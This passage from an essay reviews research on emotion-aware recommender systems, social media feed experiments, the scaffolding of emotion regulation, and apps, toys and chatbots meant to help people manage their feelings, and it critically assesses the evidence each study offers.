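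Many companies would improve such a system by trying new recommendations on users and measuring the results. Chan and colleagues consider this unethical here, because a person with dementia may be unable to skip an upsetting song or say that it is upsetting. Instead they trained a simulator, which they call a world model. Given a person's history and a possible next song, it predicts four things: how much of the song the person will play (engagement), whether they will like it (rating), and their valence and arousal. A utility function combines these predictions into a single score:

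R = λr·rating + λe·engagement + λv·valence + λa·arousal

Each λ is a weight between −1 and 1 that LUCID can set to suit its goal. The system tries to raise quantities with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, and it ignores those with a weight of zero.

The weights matter a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that LUCID ignores rating and engagement, and the simulator predicts the following for two songs.

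| | Predicted valence | Predicted arousal | Score if λv = 0.5 and λa = 0.5 | Score if λv = 0.5 and λa = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Song B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 | −0.025 |

The first pair of weights picks song B because it is more rousing, even though song A should leave the listener happier. The second pair, for someone who wants to calm down, picks song A. Chan and colleagues used the first pair in their experiments. That pair suits a listener who wants energy, but it would be a poor choice for the woman after her argument. Chan and colleagues leave it to future work to switch the weights to fit what a listener says she wants.

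The formula also has no stopping point. With a negative weight on arousal, lower arousal always scores higher, so a system that followed the formula strictly would try to put even a calm listener to sleep. Zeng's distance formula doesn't have this problem, because it measures distance to a particular target.

Chan and colleagues then trained the part that chooses songs, called the policy. They began by training it to copy LUCID's existing recommender. Next they looked for moments when a listener had responded badly to a song, and gathered possible replacements, half of them similar to the failed song and half random. The simulator scored the replacements with R, and the researchers paired the best one with the original. They trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method better known from training chatbots. For each pair, it minimises this quantity:

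loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(new) / p₀(new)) − log(p(old) / p₀(old))])

Here p(new) and p(old) are the policy's probabilities of choosing the replacement and the original song, and p₀ denotes the same probabilities for the copy of the old recommender. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the policy becomes more likely than the copy to choose the replacement and less likely to choose the original. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the copy, which the researchers regard as a safety measure because the old recommender already has a track record with patients.

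### What the simulator found

In simulated sessions of five songs, the new policy raised predicted valence by 4.0 percent compared with the copy, from 0.480 to 0.499, and predicted arousal by 3.7 percent, from 0.433 to 0.449. Predicted ratings fell by 4.2 percent and engagement by 5.2 percent. The very small improvement in predicted mood, despite slightly lower ratings, is at least some evidence that a system can be designed to optimize something other than how much listeners like the songs.

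The researchers also tried a greedy policy, which always picks the song with the highest predicted score. It reached a predicted valence of 0.610 and an arousal of 0.550, far above the others. But it used only about 14 of the 6,988 songs in the catalogue (0.2 percent), while the trained policy used about 150 and the copy about 200. A person who heard the same 14 songs every evening would soon tire of them, which the simulator evidently didn't capture well.

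These gains were measured in simulation, not with real listeners. The simulator that picked the better song in each training pair also graded the final result, so a policy could score well by learning the simulator's mistakes. Chan and colleagues warn of this themselves. They trust the general pattern more than the size of the gains, and say that a test on real listeners under clinical supervision is still needed.

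### Predicting a mood is not the same as changing it

The simulator predicted real moods fairly well. For people whose data it was not trained on, it explained 42.6 percent of the variation in valence after a session and 37.9 percent of the variation in arousal. To find out which information this accuracy depended on, the researchers removed one kind at a time and retrained the model.

Without the user's history, the figures fell to 4.2 percent for valence and 4.6 percent for arousal. Without past feedback (earlier ratings, engagement and mood reports), they fell to 3.2 percent for valence and slightly below zero for arousal. But when the researchers removed the song the system was about to recommend, valence fell only to 40.0 percent and arousal stayed at 37.9 percent, which were changes within the noise.

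The simulator could predict how people would feel almost as well without knowing what they were about to hear, because it relied mainly on how they had felt and behaved before. Someone who is usually cheerful after a session will probably be cheerful after the next one, whatever the app plays. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that the app can change how people feel by choosing what to play.

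This makes the policy results harder to interpret. The simulator predicted a valence of 0.20 after random songs and 0.61 after greedy choices, a large gap for an input that hardly improved its predictions about real people. Chan and colleagues attribute the low figure to how the simulator handles combinations of songs and histories that aren't in its data. If so, the high figure may be an artefact too, because the greedy policy also produces such combinations. The simulator adds its own predictions to the listener's history after each song, so an early error can grow over the session.

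The songs may still affect mood. LUCID's old recommender chose nearly all the music, and if it chose sensibly, most people heard songs that suited them, leaving little variation for a model to learn from. People also rated their mood only once per session, so the effect of any single song would be hard to detect. To measure the songs' effects, researchers would have to randomly assign different songs to similar people and compare their moods. LUCID's ethical objection to experimenting on listeners is reasonable, but it keeps the company from learning the effect of songs on mood, on which its system depends.

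### A feed that reacts to bad days

A group at Pennsylvania State University designed a video feed with a different compromise between engagement and mood. Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, let the feed pick the most engaging videos as long as the user seems to be doing well. After three days in a row of mostly negative or neutral emotion, it switches to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward:

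reward = engagement + α × emotional recovery + β × change in causal features

The recovery term is a fixed bonus the system receives when a user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one. The causal features are factors, such as viewing time, that influence how a user feels the next day, according to a statistical analysis. Jain and colleagues report that the design cut the average number of negative days from 5.22 to 2.14 and reduced average engagement by 2.25 percent.

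All 1,000 users in the study were simulated, and so were their emotions. The researchers grouped the simulated days by behaviour and named each group after an emotion. A day with a lot of scrolling and little watching counted as "stressed", and a burst of likes and shares counted as "excited". Their model then predicted emotions with 98.3 percent accuracy, but this only means that it could reproduce labels the researchers had derived from behaviour.

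The labels also make it hard to distinguish a better mood from more viewing. If stress means scrolling without watching, a feed that gets people to watch more will appear to relieve stress. A real user who watches videos for three hours because she can't face her email might be labeled happy. Even in the simulation, viewing time was among the strongest causes of both next-day happiness and next-day stress, which makes the results hard to interpret.

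Another of the paper's results undermines its main claim. When the researchers removed the emotional part of the reward, users averaged 15.45 negative days instead of 14.98, a small difference. They also recovered slightly faster, in 7.74 days instead of 7.82, although the paper says recovery became slower. The bonus is also worrying because it rewards recovering but not staying well. A system that maximised it would gain more from a user who kept sinking and recovering than from one who was content all month.

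### An app that acts before the skip

Both of these systems wait for something to go wrong, whether a disliked song or three bad days. MeloTune, the iPhone app that Xu describes, tries to act first. Xu, who works for the company SYM.BOT, argues that a skip arrives too late, because by then the listener's mood has already moved on. The app therefore estimates the listener's mood and how fast it is changing, and projects it five minutes ahead:

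target = current mood + (rate of change × 5 minutes) + adjustment for intent

Suppose the woman's energy is 60 on the app's scale of 0 to 99 and is falling by 3 points a minute, so the app projects that it will be 45 in five minutes. If the app infers that she wants to calm down, it subtracts another 15 and looks for music at 30. It checks every five minutes and replaces the playlist if the new target differs from the old one by more than 15 points on either scale.

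The app infers the listener's intent as well as her mood. In tests on held-out sessions, it chose the correct intent from six categories 69 percent of the time. Its estimates of energy were off by an average of 18.2 points, more than the 15-point change that triggers a new playlist. The app could therefore change the music because of its own error while her mood stayed the same. Xu trained the model on 204 of their own listening sessions, so it may be less accurate for other people.

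MeloTune adjusts its estimate of how arousing a genre is for each listener. It tracks skips, completed songs and volume changes, and compares its mood estimates with any mood the listener enters. For one listener, it lowered its arousal estimate for pop after 22 observations. Xu presents this to show that the mechanism runs, and reports no controlled comparison with an app that lacks it.

Predicting a mood also risks causing it. When the app detects no particular intent, it queues music for the mood it predicts. If the woman is getting gloomier, it could play gloomier songs, which could make her gloomier still. Xu found a similar loop between two phones that shared their listeners' moods. Each phone changed its music in response to the other, treated the new music as a change in its listener's mood, and sent that change back. The fix was to ignore for 60 seconds the mood of music that came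 from the other phone.

When a listener skips a song, she notices that it isn't helping and does something about it. An app that predicted every skip would spare her the nuisance, but it would also remove a small occasion for her to monitor her own mood.

### What the objectives leave out

LUCID's utility function has no term for people's ability to regulate their moods without the app. The Penn State reward has none either, although Jain and colleagues name long-term resilience as one of their aims. MeloTune follows fixed rules rather than maximising a reward, and Xu's planned tests will measure skips, session length, satisfaction and forecast accuracy.

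Such a term would be easy to write into LUCID's formula, but the company would first have to measure how people cope when the app is off. This may not be worth doing for many of its clinical users. A person with advanced dementia may never regain the ability to calm herself, and an hour of comfort is a good result. The measurement matters more for the consumer app. If a user learns to settle down at night without music and stops opening the app, the formula does not count this as a success, because it scores only the songs she plays.

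## How far selected content changes what people feel

To learn how strongly a feed affects people's moods, researchers have to test it on real people rather than simulated users, changing what they see and measuring how they feel. Researchers have run several such experiments on social media, first from inside Facebook and later without any platform's help. Posts clearly change how people feel while they are reading. Over weeks, the average effects are mostly small, and in one recent trial people who saw fewer nasty posts ended up more anxious and depressed.

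### The 2014 Facebook experiment

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether people can pick up their friends' emotions just by reading their posts.

Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained one from a list of negative words. One group of users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer of the negative ones. Each time someone loaded their feed, Facebook left out each of these posts with a probability between 10 and 90 percent, depending on the user. The posts stayed on the friends' own pages, and Facebook did not filter private messages. Each group had its own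 control group, whose feeds lost a similar number of posts at random.

The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by about 0.1 percentage points and that of negative words rose by 0.04. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another, which researchers use to compare effects measured on different scales. Users wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the largest effect amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people.

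Kramer and colleagues did not ask users how they felt. They note that word counts of this kind correlate with other measures of well-being, including self-reports, but a program that looks for single words can score "I'm not happy" as positive. People also adjust what they write to their audience. Someone whose friends all seem to be having a bad week might not post about a holiday she enjoyed. Kramer and colleagues argue that copying can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. This is a good argument against the idea that users were repeating their friends' words, but a weaker one against the idea that they were matching their friends' tone.

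The public argument was mostly about consent. The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, decided that its programme for protecting research participants did not cover the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In July 2014 PNAS, the journal that published the paper, added an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* by its editor-in-chief, Verma. Verma defended the decision to publish and accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on research with human subjects. But he called it a matter of concern that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

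The paper also describes the experiment as one of the tests Facebook continually runs to learn which posts people find engaging. Other such tests may well have shifted people's moods about as much without anyone measuring it.

### Asking people about the posts they see

In the newer experiments, researchers ask people how they feel. They can also now work without a platform's cooperation by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that records their feed or rearranges it before it appears.

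In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied how Twitter's ranking algorithm affected its users. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users read all the tweets in random order and rated how happy, angry, sad and anxious each one made them feel.

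Milli and colleagues predicted that the algorithm's tweets would leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that companies keep the rankings that bring users back. Happiness did rise, by 0.12 standard deviations, but so did anger (0.27), anxiety (0.12) and sadness (0.09). For political tweets alone, anger rose by 0.37.

Readers wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. A third timeline, which the researchers built from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the algorithm's did. A platform could therefore improve how people feel by asking them what they want, although this test had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from. Participants also stopped to rate every tweet, whereas someone scrolling may skip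 most tweets and dwell on one that upsets them.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues measured people's feelings while they scrolled through X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published a revised version in 2025. Affective polarization is hostility towards the other political party. The experiment lasted ten days, starting with a three-day baseline, and 1,256 people completed it. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that contained at least four.

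The extension pushed the flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Participants rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys placed among the posts. Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 5.1 points less angry and 3.7 points less sad, while people who saw more were 5.1 points angrier and 4.4 points sadder. Neither change affected how calm or excited they felt. On the scale, 0 meant "none at all" and 25 meant "a little", so a 5-point change is a fifth of the distance between them.

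In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, the control group saw the survey just after a hostile post, while the others saw it where such a post would have been. In the experiment that added hostile posts, the groups were reversed. The 5 points are therefore best understood as the effect of having just scrolled past something hostile, rather than as a change in how someone felt all evening. This would also explain why the two effects on anger were the same size, even though one extension demoted about 85 posts per person per day and the other added only about 11.

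After the experiment, participants reported how often they had felt various emotions on social media over the previous week. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effects in these reports and concluded that the changes in feeling were probably short-lived. Alternatively, people may not remember a week of small irritations well enough to report them.

### What happens over weeks and months

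The longest of these experiments ran for six months around the same election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. One ranking promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources.

The researchers mainly wanted to reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties, and they reduced it by about 0.03 standard deviations. They found no effect on well-being. People rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The two rankings that contributed most to this decline were the one that added news and one that showed people posts contradicting political stereotypes. The team's blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing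 Engagement*, also reports no effects in the short surveys inside the feed.

This may be partly because participants had limited exposure to the new rankings. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. None of the five rankings used estimates of anyone's mood, so we can't tell from the result what a feed designed to cheer people up could do over six months.

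*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial by some of the same researchers. For six weeks, they hid posts and comments on the same three platforms if software rated them toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Participants answered standard questionnaires about symptoms of anxiety and depression before and after. Surprisingly, among the 664 people analysed, those with the cleaner feeds got worse compared with the controls, by 0.15 standard deviations. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

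Hiding a similar amount of harmless content at random had no effect, so the disruption of having posts disappear doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers think the explanation is social. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and symptoms worsened more for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances. Symptoms barely changed for people who mostly used Reddit, which is organised around topics more than friendships. If a woman reads her sister's furious post about the election, it may spoil her next ten minutes, but she learns what her sister is upset about. A filter that hid every such post could leave her calmer in the moment but more isolated by the end of the month.

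This would reconcile the result with the anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured, but it needs replication. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled were in the main analysis, although dropping out was unrelated to which group they were in. The researchers added the loneliness questions partway through, so that finding is based on fewer people. The main estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.05 to 0.25. But the difference was still there when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues surveyed people again at twelve weeks, so a brief period of adjustment is unlikely to explain it.

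### Leaving the platform altogether

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) tested a much bigger change. Before the 2020 US election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid about a quarter of the participants to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest to deactivate for only the first week. Afterwards they asked everyone how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

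Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of outcomes they tested. Allcott and colleagues compare these figures with a review of 419 trials of psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy, which improved well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so the effect of leaving Facebook was a little over a fifth as large.

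Deactivation studies can't isolate the effect of selected content, because deactivating an account removes the ranking, the friends' news and the adverts all at once. People also move to other apps. Phone-tracking data from some participants showed that those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it that way. The experiment therefore mostly compares using Facebook or Instagram with using other apps, rather than with having no feeds at all.

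### What a small average can mean

The Facebook result, an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations, is probably too small for a person to notice. Allcott and colleagues calculate that if scores on the mood index follow a bell curve and everyone improved by exactly that amount, a person in the middle would move from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th.

Now take a million people like her and look at the 100,000 with the lowest scores. On a bell curve, these are the people more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average. If everyone moves up by 0.06, the share still below that line is

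Φ(−1.28 − 0.06) = Φ(−1.34) ≈ 9.0 percent

where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a value. The 100,000 become about 90,000. A change too small for one person to feel would leave about 10,000 fewer people with scores that low, which a health ministry might care about a great deal.

That calculation assumes everyone benefits equally, and they probably don't. The same average could come from very different patterns. The first row below shows the case just described, and the other two are invented.

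| Pattern | Change in standard deviations | Where people who started in the middle end up |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains a little | +0.06 for everyone | 52nd percentile |
| A few people gain a lot | +0.60 for one in ten, 0 for the rest | 73rd percentile for one in ten, 50th for the rest |
| Some gain and some lose | +0.22 for half, −0.10 for the other half | 59th percentile for half, 46th for the other half |

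We can't tell from the average alone which pattern is closest to the truth, because nobody can spend the same six weeks both on and off Facebook. Comparing subgroups helps a little. Leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 standard deviations among women aged 18 to 24, while the estimates for younger men and for older users of both sexes were less than half as large. The benefit of leaving Facebook was larger among people over 35. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and the differences between the four Instagram groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062). The Instagram figure is a good reason to run another trial with young women, but I would not treat it as an established effect.

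Kramer and colleagues also argued that even their smallest effect, 0.001 standard deviations, would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. Multiplying a tiny effect by a huge number of users is reasonable only if the effect is real, lasts long enough to matter and stays the same when everyone's feed changes. That last condition may not hold. Stray and colleagues point out that their experiment could not capture how people who post would respond if a whole platform adopted a new ranking. If calmer posts reached more readers, people might write more of them, and the total effect could be larger than experiments on scattered individuals would show.

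### Whether anyone measured regulatory capacity

None of these researchers report a measure of how well people can regulate their emotions on their own. Stray and colleagues came closest to a broad survey, with ten main outcomes, but the plan they published in *Dependent Variables* groups its planned measures under conflict, information and well-being. The questionnaires that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used measure how often people have had symptoms. They don't cover what people did about those symptoms or test how people handle an upsetting situation unaided.

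Changes in feeling don't measure changes in people's ability to regulate their emotions. People who saw fewer hostile posts may just have had less to be angry about, and people whose symptoms worsened when the toxic posts disappeared may have been lonelier but no worse at coping.

The deactivation experiment looks more informative, because it took the system away. If most users depended on Facebook to manage their feelings, we might expect them to feel worse without it, but on average they felt slightly better. However, most of them had other apps to use instead. The design would also have missed an early drop in mood, since the control group left for the first week too and the final survey asked only about the past four weeks. And the experiment included only people willing to give up their account for $25 a week, which probably ruled out many of the people who would have found leaving hardest.

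## When outside help builds the skill of regulating emotions

Parents, therapists and the designers of some apps hope that their help will teach people to cope with their emotions, whereas hiding angry posts doesn't teach anyone to cope with anger. The usual model for this kind of help is a parent who does less as the child does more.

### From being calmed to calming oneself

*Conceptualizing Emotion Regulation and Coregulation as Family-Level Phenomena* mentions a few ways babies deal with distress. These include looking away and self-comforting, along with protesting and smiling, which get other people to act. Beyond that, babies rely mostly on a caregiver to calm them. *A theory of intervention model to define the essential characteristics of music*, a paper on music and early emotional development, describes three stages. In infancy, caregiver and baby regulate the baby's feelings together,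 which psychologists call co-regulation. Toddlers start to regulate their own feelings with a caregiver's coaching and example. Preschoolers practise this more independently.

Suppose a three-year-old is screaming because her tower has collapsed. A year ago, her father would have picked her up and rocked her. Now he tells her she's cross because it fell down, and suggests taking a big breath. In another year, he may only ask what would help. According to *Development of motivational self-regulation in childhood*, this kind of help teaches children to name their emotions and what causes them, and they gradually learn to meet the needs behind those emotions themselves.

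Prompt, sensitive care predicts fewer emotional and behavioural problems later, while harsh or withdrawn care predicts more, according to *Studying caregiver-infant co-regulation in dynamic, diverse cultural contexts*. *Emotion Regulation and Parent Co-Regulation in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* links parents' emotional coaching to lower physiological stress in children. These are correlations, and an easygoing baby is easier to respond to sensitively. The evidence is stronger on the order in which children take over regulating their emotions than on how much of that change parents' coaching causes.

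Adults still use other people to manage their feelings. In *Interpersonal Emotion Regulation*, Zaki and Williams distinguish processes that depend on how the other person responds from those that don't. Suppose the woman who argued with her manager rings a friend. If the friend's reassurance calms her, the call helped because of the friend's response. But if she realises while describing the argument that she is frightened rather than angry, the call would have helped however the friend responded, and she could have done the same by writing in a notebook. A chatbot can help her in both ways, and she may find it hard to tell which one made her feel better.

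### Scaffolding and fading

In 1976, the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped young children build a wooden pyramid. They used the term scaffolding for help that lets a learner do something she couldn't manage alone. In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, Hendrick lists six things a tutor does: get the child interested, simplify the task, keep the child on it, point out what matters, demonstrate, and keep frustration under control. So part of the tutor's job was to regulate the child's emotions, even when the task was a wooden puzzle.

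Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, argues that help is scaffolding only if it fades, with the helper doing less as the learner does more. Pea calls help that never fades "distributed intelligence", because the ability belongs to the person and the tool together. Such help can be appropriate, since many activities are impossible without a computer and training people to do without one would be pointless. But a designer who says that an app scaffolds emotion regulation should be able to say when the app will stop helping.

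Wood (2021) gives a good example of fading in *The Why?*, the text of a 2002 talk. Two six-year-olds were playing at shops with a 10-pence coin and some pennies. The boy counted the coin as one. The girl picked it up, said that it was ten, counted on slowly from there, and then let him try. The next day the researchers gave the boy several such problems on his own, and he could do them. They had chosen children who were close to getting the idea, so most lessons won't go this well. But they did test the boy without the girl's help, whereas few researchers have tested users of emotion regulation apps without the app.

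Wood describes the tutor's task as moving "from doing, to guiding, to fading", and thinks holding back is among the hardest parts. A chatbot has to hold back too. If the woman asks how else she could see the argument and the chatbot gives her four finished reappraisals, she has no chance to think of one herself.

Holding back help well is difficult. In 1978, Wood and two colleagues tested a simple rule with 32 children, giving more help after a failure and less after a success. The rule seemed to work far better than three other ways of teaching. Hendrick reports that Nienke Smit and colleagues have since repeated the experiment with 285 children at 26 locations, and found no advantage in how well the children did or how efficiently and independently they worked. The original result may have come from eight unusually keen children in one group.

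Smit's team tested how to adjust help from one attempt to the next as very young children worked on a puzzle. They didn't test withdrawing help over several weeks, so fading may still be a good idea. But their result is evidence against programming it with a rule such as "one hint fewer after each success". Wood similarly admitted that nobody can say in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle.

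### Conditions for help to leave a skill behind

Suppose the woman has another argument next month and has left her phone at home. She will have to notice what she feels, choose a strategy, carry it out and check whether it is working. Help before then should prepare her better if it lets her practise those steps. This suggests three conditions: she notices and names the feeling, she chooses the strategy or at least understands it, and she does part of the work herself. The help also has to shrink over time, because she will eventually be alone, and she has to use the strategy somewhere other than where she learned it, because the situation will be different.

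These conditions are mostly inferred from child development, teaching research and what people need to do when they are alone. The evidence varies a lot from one condition to another.

*Efficacy of digital technologies aimed at enhancing emotion regulation skills* (Jadhakhan et al., 2022), a review of ten studies, includes some encouraging studies, though without comparison groups, of technology that helps people notice and name their emotions. In one, ten stressed employees charted their moods on their phones several times a day for a month. They reported being more aware of their emotions, and some spotted patterns and changed their routines. In another, homeless adolescent mothers used a mindfulness app with a wristband that measured sweat, and said it helped them identify what they were feeling during tense moments with their children and families. In both studies, the phone was still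 prompting people to notice their emotions, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they would do so unprompted.

The argument that people should understand the strategy they are using rests on an analogy with school. Pea worries that pupils who fill in templates in science software may be "parroting" the forms of scientific thinking, and asks whether they still use those forms once the software is gone. Similarly, someone could tap through a "reframe your thought" screen every evening without understanding what reframing is. Slovak and colleagues found that apps built around reminders mostly prompt people to notice their feelings or point them to a range of strategies, without teaching them how to use one.

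The best evidence that people need to do some of the work themselves comes from *Helping Others Regulate Emotion Predicts Increased Regulation of One's Own Emotions* (Doré et al., 2017). Participants used Panoply, an anonymous website where people described stressful experiences and replied to each other. The site trained users to write replies that accepted the other person's feelings or offered a reappraisal. Users could also point out distortions in someone's thinking. Over three weeks, the 84 people who completed the study posted an average of about three problems each and helped others about 18 times.

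People who helped others more, relative to how much they posted, reported a larger increase in how often they used reappraisal in their own lives and a larger fall in depressive symptoms. Posting more problems, which brought in more replies, predicted neither change. Doré et al. point to research showing that people learn a skill better when they generate the content themselves. Helpers do this when they write a reappraisal for a stranger, who only has to read it.

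However, users chose how much to help, so more motivated people may both have helped more and improved more, although the users who helped most hadn't started out less depressed or more inclined to reappraise. Messages of acceptance also predicted improvement about as well as reappraisals did, which is some evidence against the idea that the benefit came from practising reappraisal. Perhaps it came from taking someone else's point of view, since people who used the word "you" more often in their messages also came to reappraise more.

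The evidence for the website as a whole is stronger. An earlier analysis compared Panoply users with people randomly assigned to a version where they wrote about their own problems and got no replies. Reappraisal rose more among the Panoply users, which could be due to the training, the helping, the replies or all of them together.

The case for fading comes from the research on scaffolding, which Smit's replication raises doubts about. No trial described in this section compared a programme that faded its support with a version that didn't.

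Slovak and colleagues distinguish offline help, such as an online course or a session in a therapist's office, from on-the-spot help during an upsetting moment. With either kind, using a strategy outside the setting where it was learned is a problem. People who learn a strategy offline still have to use it in a real argument, while those who learn it during an argument still have to learn to manage without the device. Slovak and colleagues found only a few systems designed to help with either transition. They also note that clinical programmes tend to work best when they cover several parts of emotion regulation rather than a single technique.

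### Trials of programmes that teach

Jadhakhan and colleagues conclude that the evidence for digital programmes is encouraging, but only four of their ten studies were randomised trials, and most were small. It also matters whether people still had the programme when the researchers measured the results.

Music eScape is an app that teaches young people to identify and manage their emotions using songs from their own music libraries. In a trial, researchers randomly gave 169 distressed people aged 16 to 25 the app either immediately or after a month's wait. At one month, the two groups did not differ in emotion regulation, distress or well-being. By six months, both had improved on five of six regulation skills. A review describes these later gains as improvements compared with controls, but by then the controls had the app too. People often join a trial when they feel unusually bad and then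 recover, so the later gains are weak evidence that the app works.

Two other randomised trials had better results. Self-guided online therapy for 98 women who had recently given birth reduced their difficulties with emotion regulation more than being on a waiting list did. In the other trial, 70 Jewish Israelis exposed to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict played either Connect Four or a phone game that trained reappraisal. Those who played the reappraisal game felt less anger and disgust. The comparison is fair because both groups played a game, but the result only shows how people felt just after training.

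The clearest measurement of emotion regulation after help ended comes from Online EmReg, a course for 91 people with traumatic brain injuries. Neuropsychologists taught it by video in 24 one-hour sessions over 12 weeks, and the last 16 sessions included practice, alone and in groups. Twelve weeks after the course ended, participants' difficulties with emotion regulation were 0.65 standard deviations lower than before it began. The course meets most of the conditions, but it had no control group and the teachers were human. The result suggests that people can keep such gains for three months, but it isn't evidence that software could produce them.

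### A toy that needs calming

Purrble is a test of whether people can learn to regulate their emotions without being taught. *A Socially Assistive Robot for Outpatient Eating Disorder Waiting-List Support* describes it as a small furry toy with no screen, artificial intelligence or internet connection. When someone picks it up, its heartbeat is fast. If they stroke it gently, the heartbeat slows, and eventually the toy purrs.

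Purrble's designers expect people to calm themselves by calming the toy. *They Don't Come With a Handbook*, a study of families, describes the longer-term theory that children will start to reach for the toy when they are upset, and that repetition will change their habits of regulation. Purrble gives no lessons, never prompts anyone to name a feeling, and doesn't gradually reduce its help. If using it made people better at regulating their emotions without it, several of the conditions above would be unnecessary.

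Williams, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), in *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people*, tested the Purrble robot in the UK with 153 people aged 16 to 25 who had recently thought about harming themselves or had done so. Everyone made a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Half also received a Purrble in the fourth week of the 13-week study. The main measure was an eight-question scale of difficulties with emotion regulation.

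| | Average difficulty score, weeks 1–3 | Average difficulty score, weeks 11–13 | Share who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purrble and safety plan | 27.9 | 25.3 | 29 percent |
| Safety plan only | 28.4 | 28.6 | 14 percent |

Adjusted for people's starting scores, age and gender identity, the difference was 3.0 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations of the final scores. About one more person reliably improved for every seven who were given the toy. That is a good result for a toy that costs around £30 including postage. Symptoms of depression and anxiety also fell more in the Purrble group, but Williams and colleagues found no significant effect on self-harm.

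The trial doesn't show that Purrble built a skill. Participants given the toy still had it in the final weeks, and the questionnaire measured their current difficulties. A participant could truthfully report fewer difficulties because the toy reliably calmed her, even if she would cope no better than before without it. The toy is meant to work partly by shifting attention, but the researchers found no significant change in their measure of attention. Participants also knew which group they were in. Those without a toy knew they would get one later, which may have made their scores look worse.

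In interviews reported in *Purrble Use Among LGBTQ+ Young People With Self-Harm Experiences* (2026), some young people said they had used the toy to develop practical strategies, although it didn't suit everyone. Some people in the trial felt guilty about neglecting it, and the researchers told them they could switch it off. Designers who want people to rely on a device less over time should probably avoid making it seem to need care.

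### Language models that guide reappraisal

Unlike a toy, a chatbot can discuss what a situation means. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* with 254 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom who had been through a breakup. All of them took a survey, and a randomly assigned group also had one conversation with overit, a chatbot that helps people reappraise the breakup. A week later, the people who had talked to the chatbot were less distressed about the breakup than the others. A smaller advantage remained after a month, although the researchers treated that comparison as exploratory.

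Since there was only one session, this benefit outlasted the help, but it might not reflect a new skill. The design of overit draws on memory reconsolidation theory, which holds that recalling a memory makes it open to change for a while. If the chatbot works that way, it may change what one breakup means to a person without making her better at handling the next. To find out, researchers would have to see how people deal with a different upset without the chatbot. The control group also had no conversation, so some of the benefit could come from writing about the breakup or from expecting to feel better.

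The chatbot built for *GenAI-DBT* (2026) comes closer to teaching people to regulate their emotions. It guides them through mindfulness exercises from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that trains this skill. Researchers randomly assigned 45 university students to use this chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot or an ordinary web page for 30 days. Students kept to the programme in 71 percent of participant-weeks with the specialised chatbot, 53 percent with the web page and 42 percent with the general-purpose chatbot.

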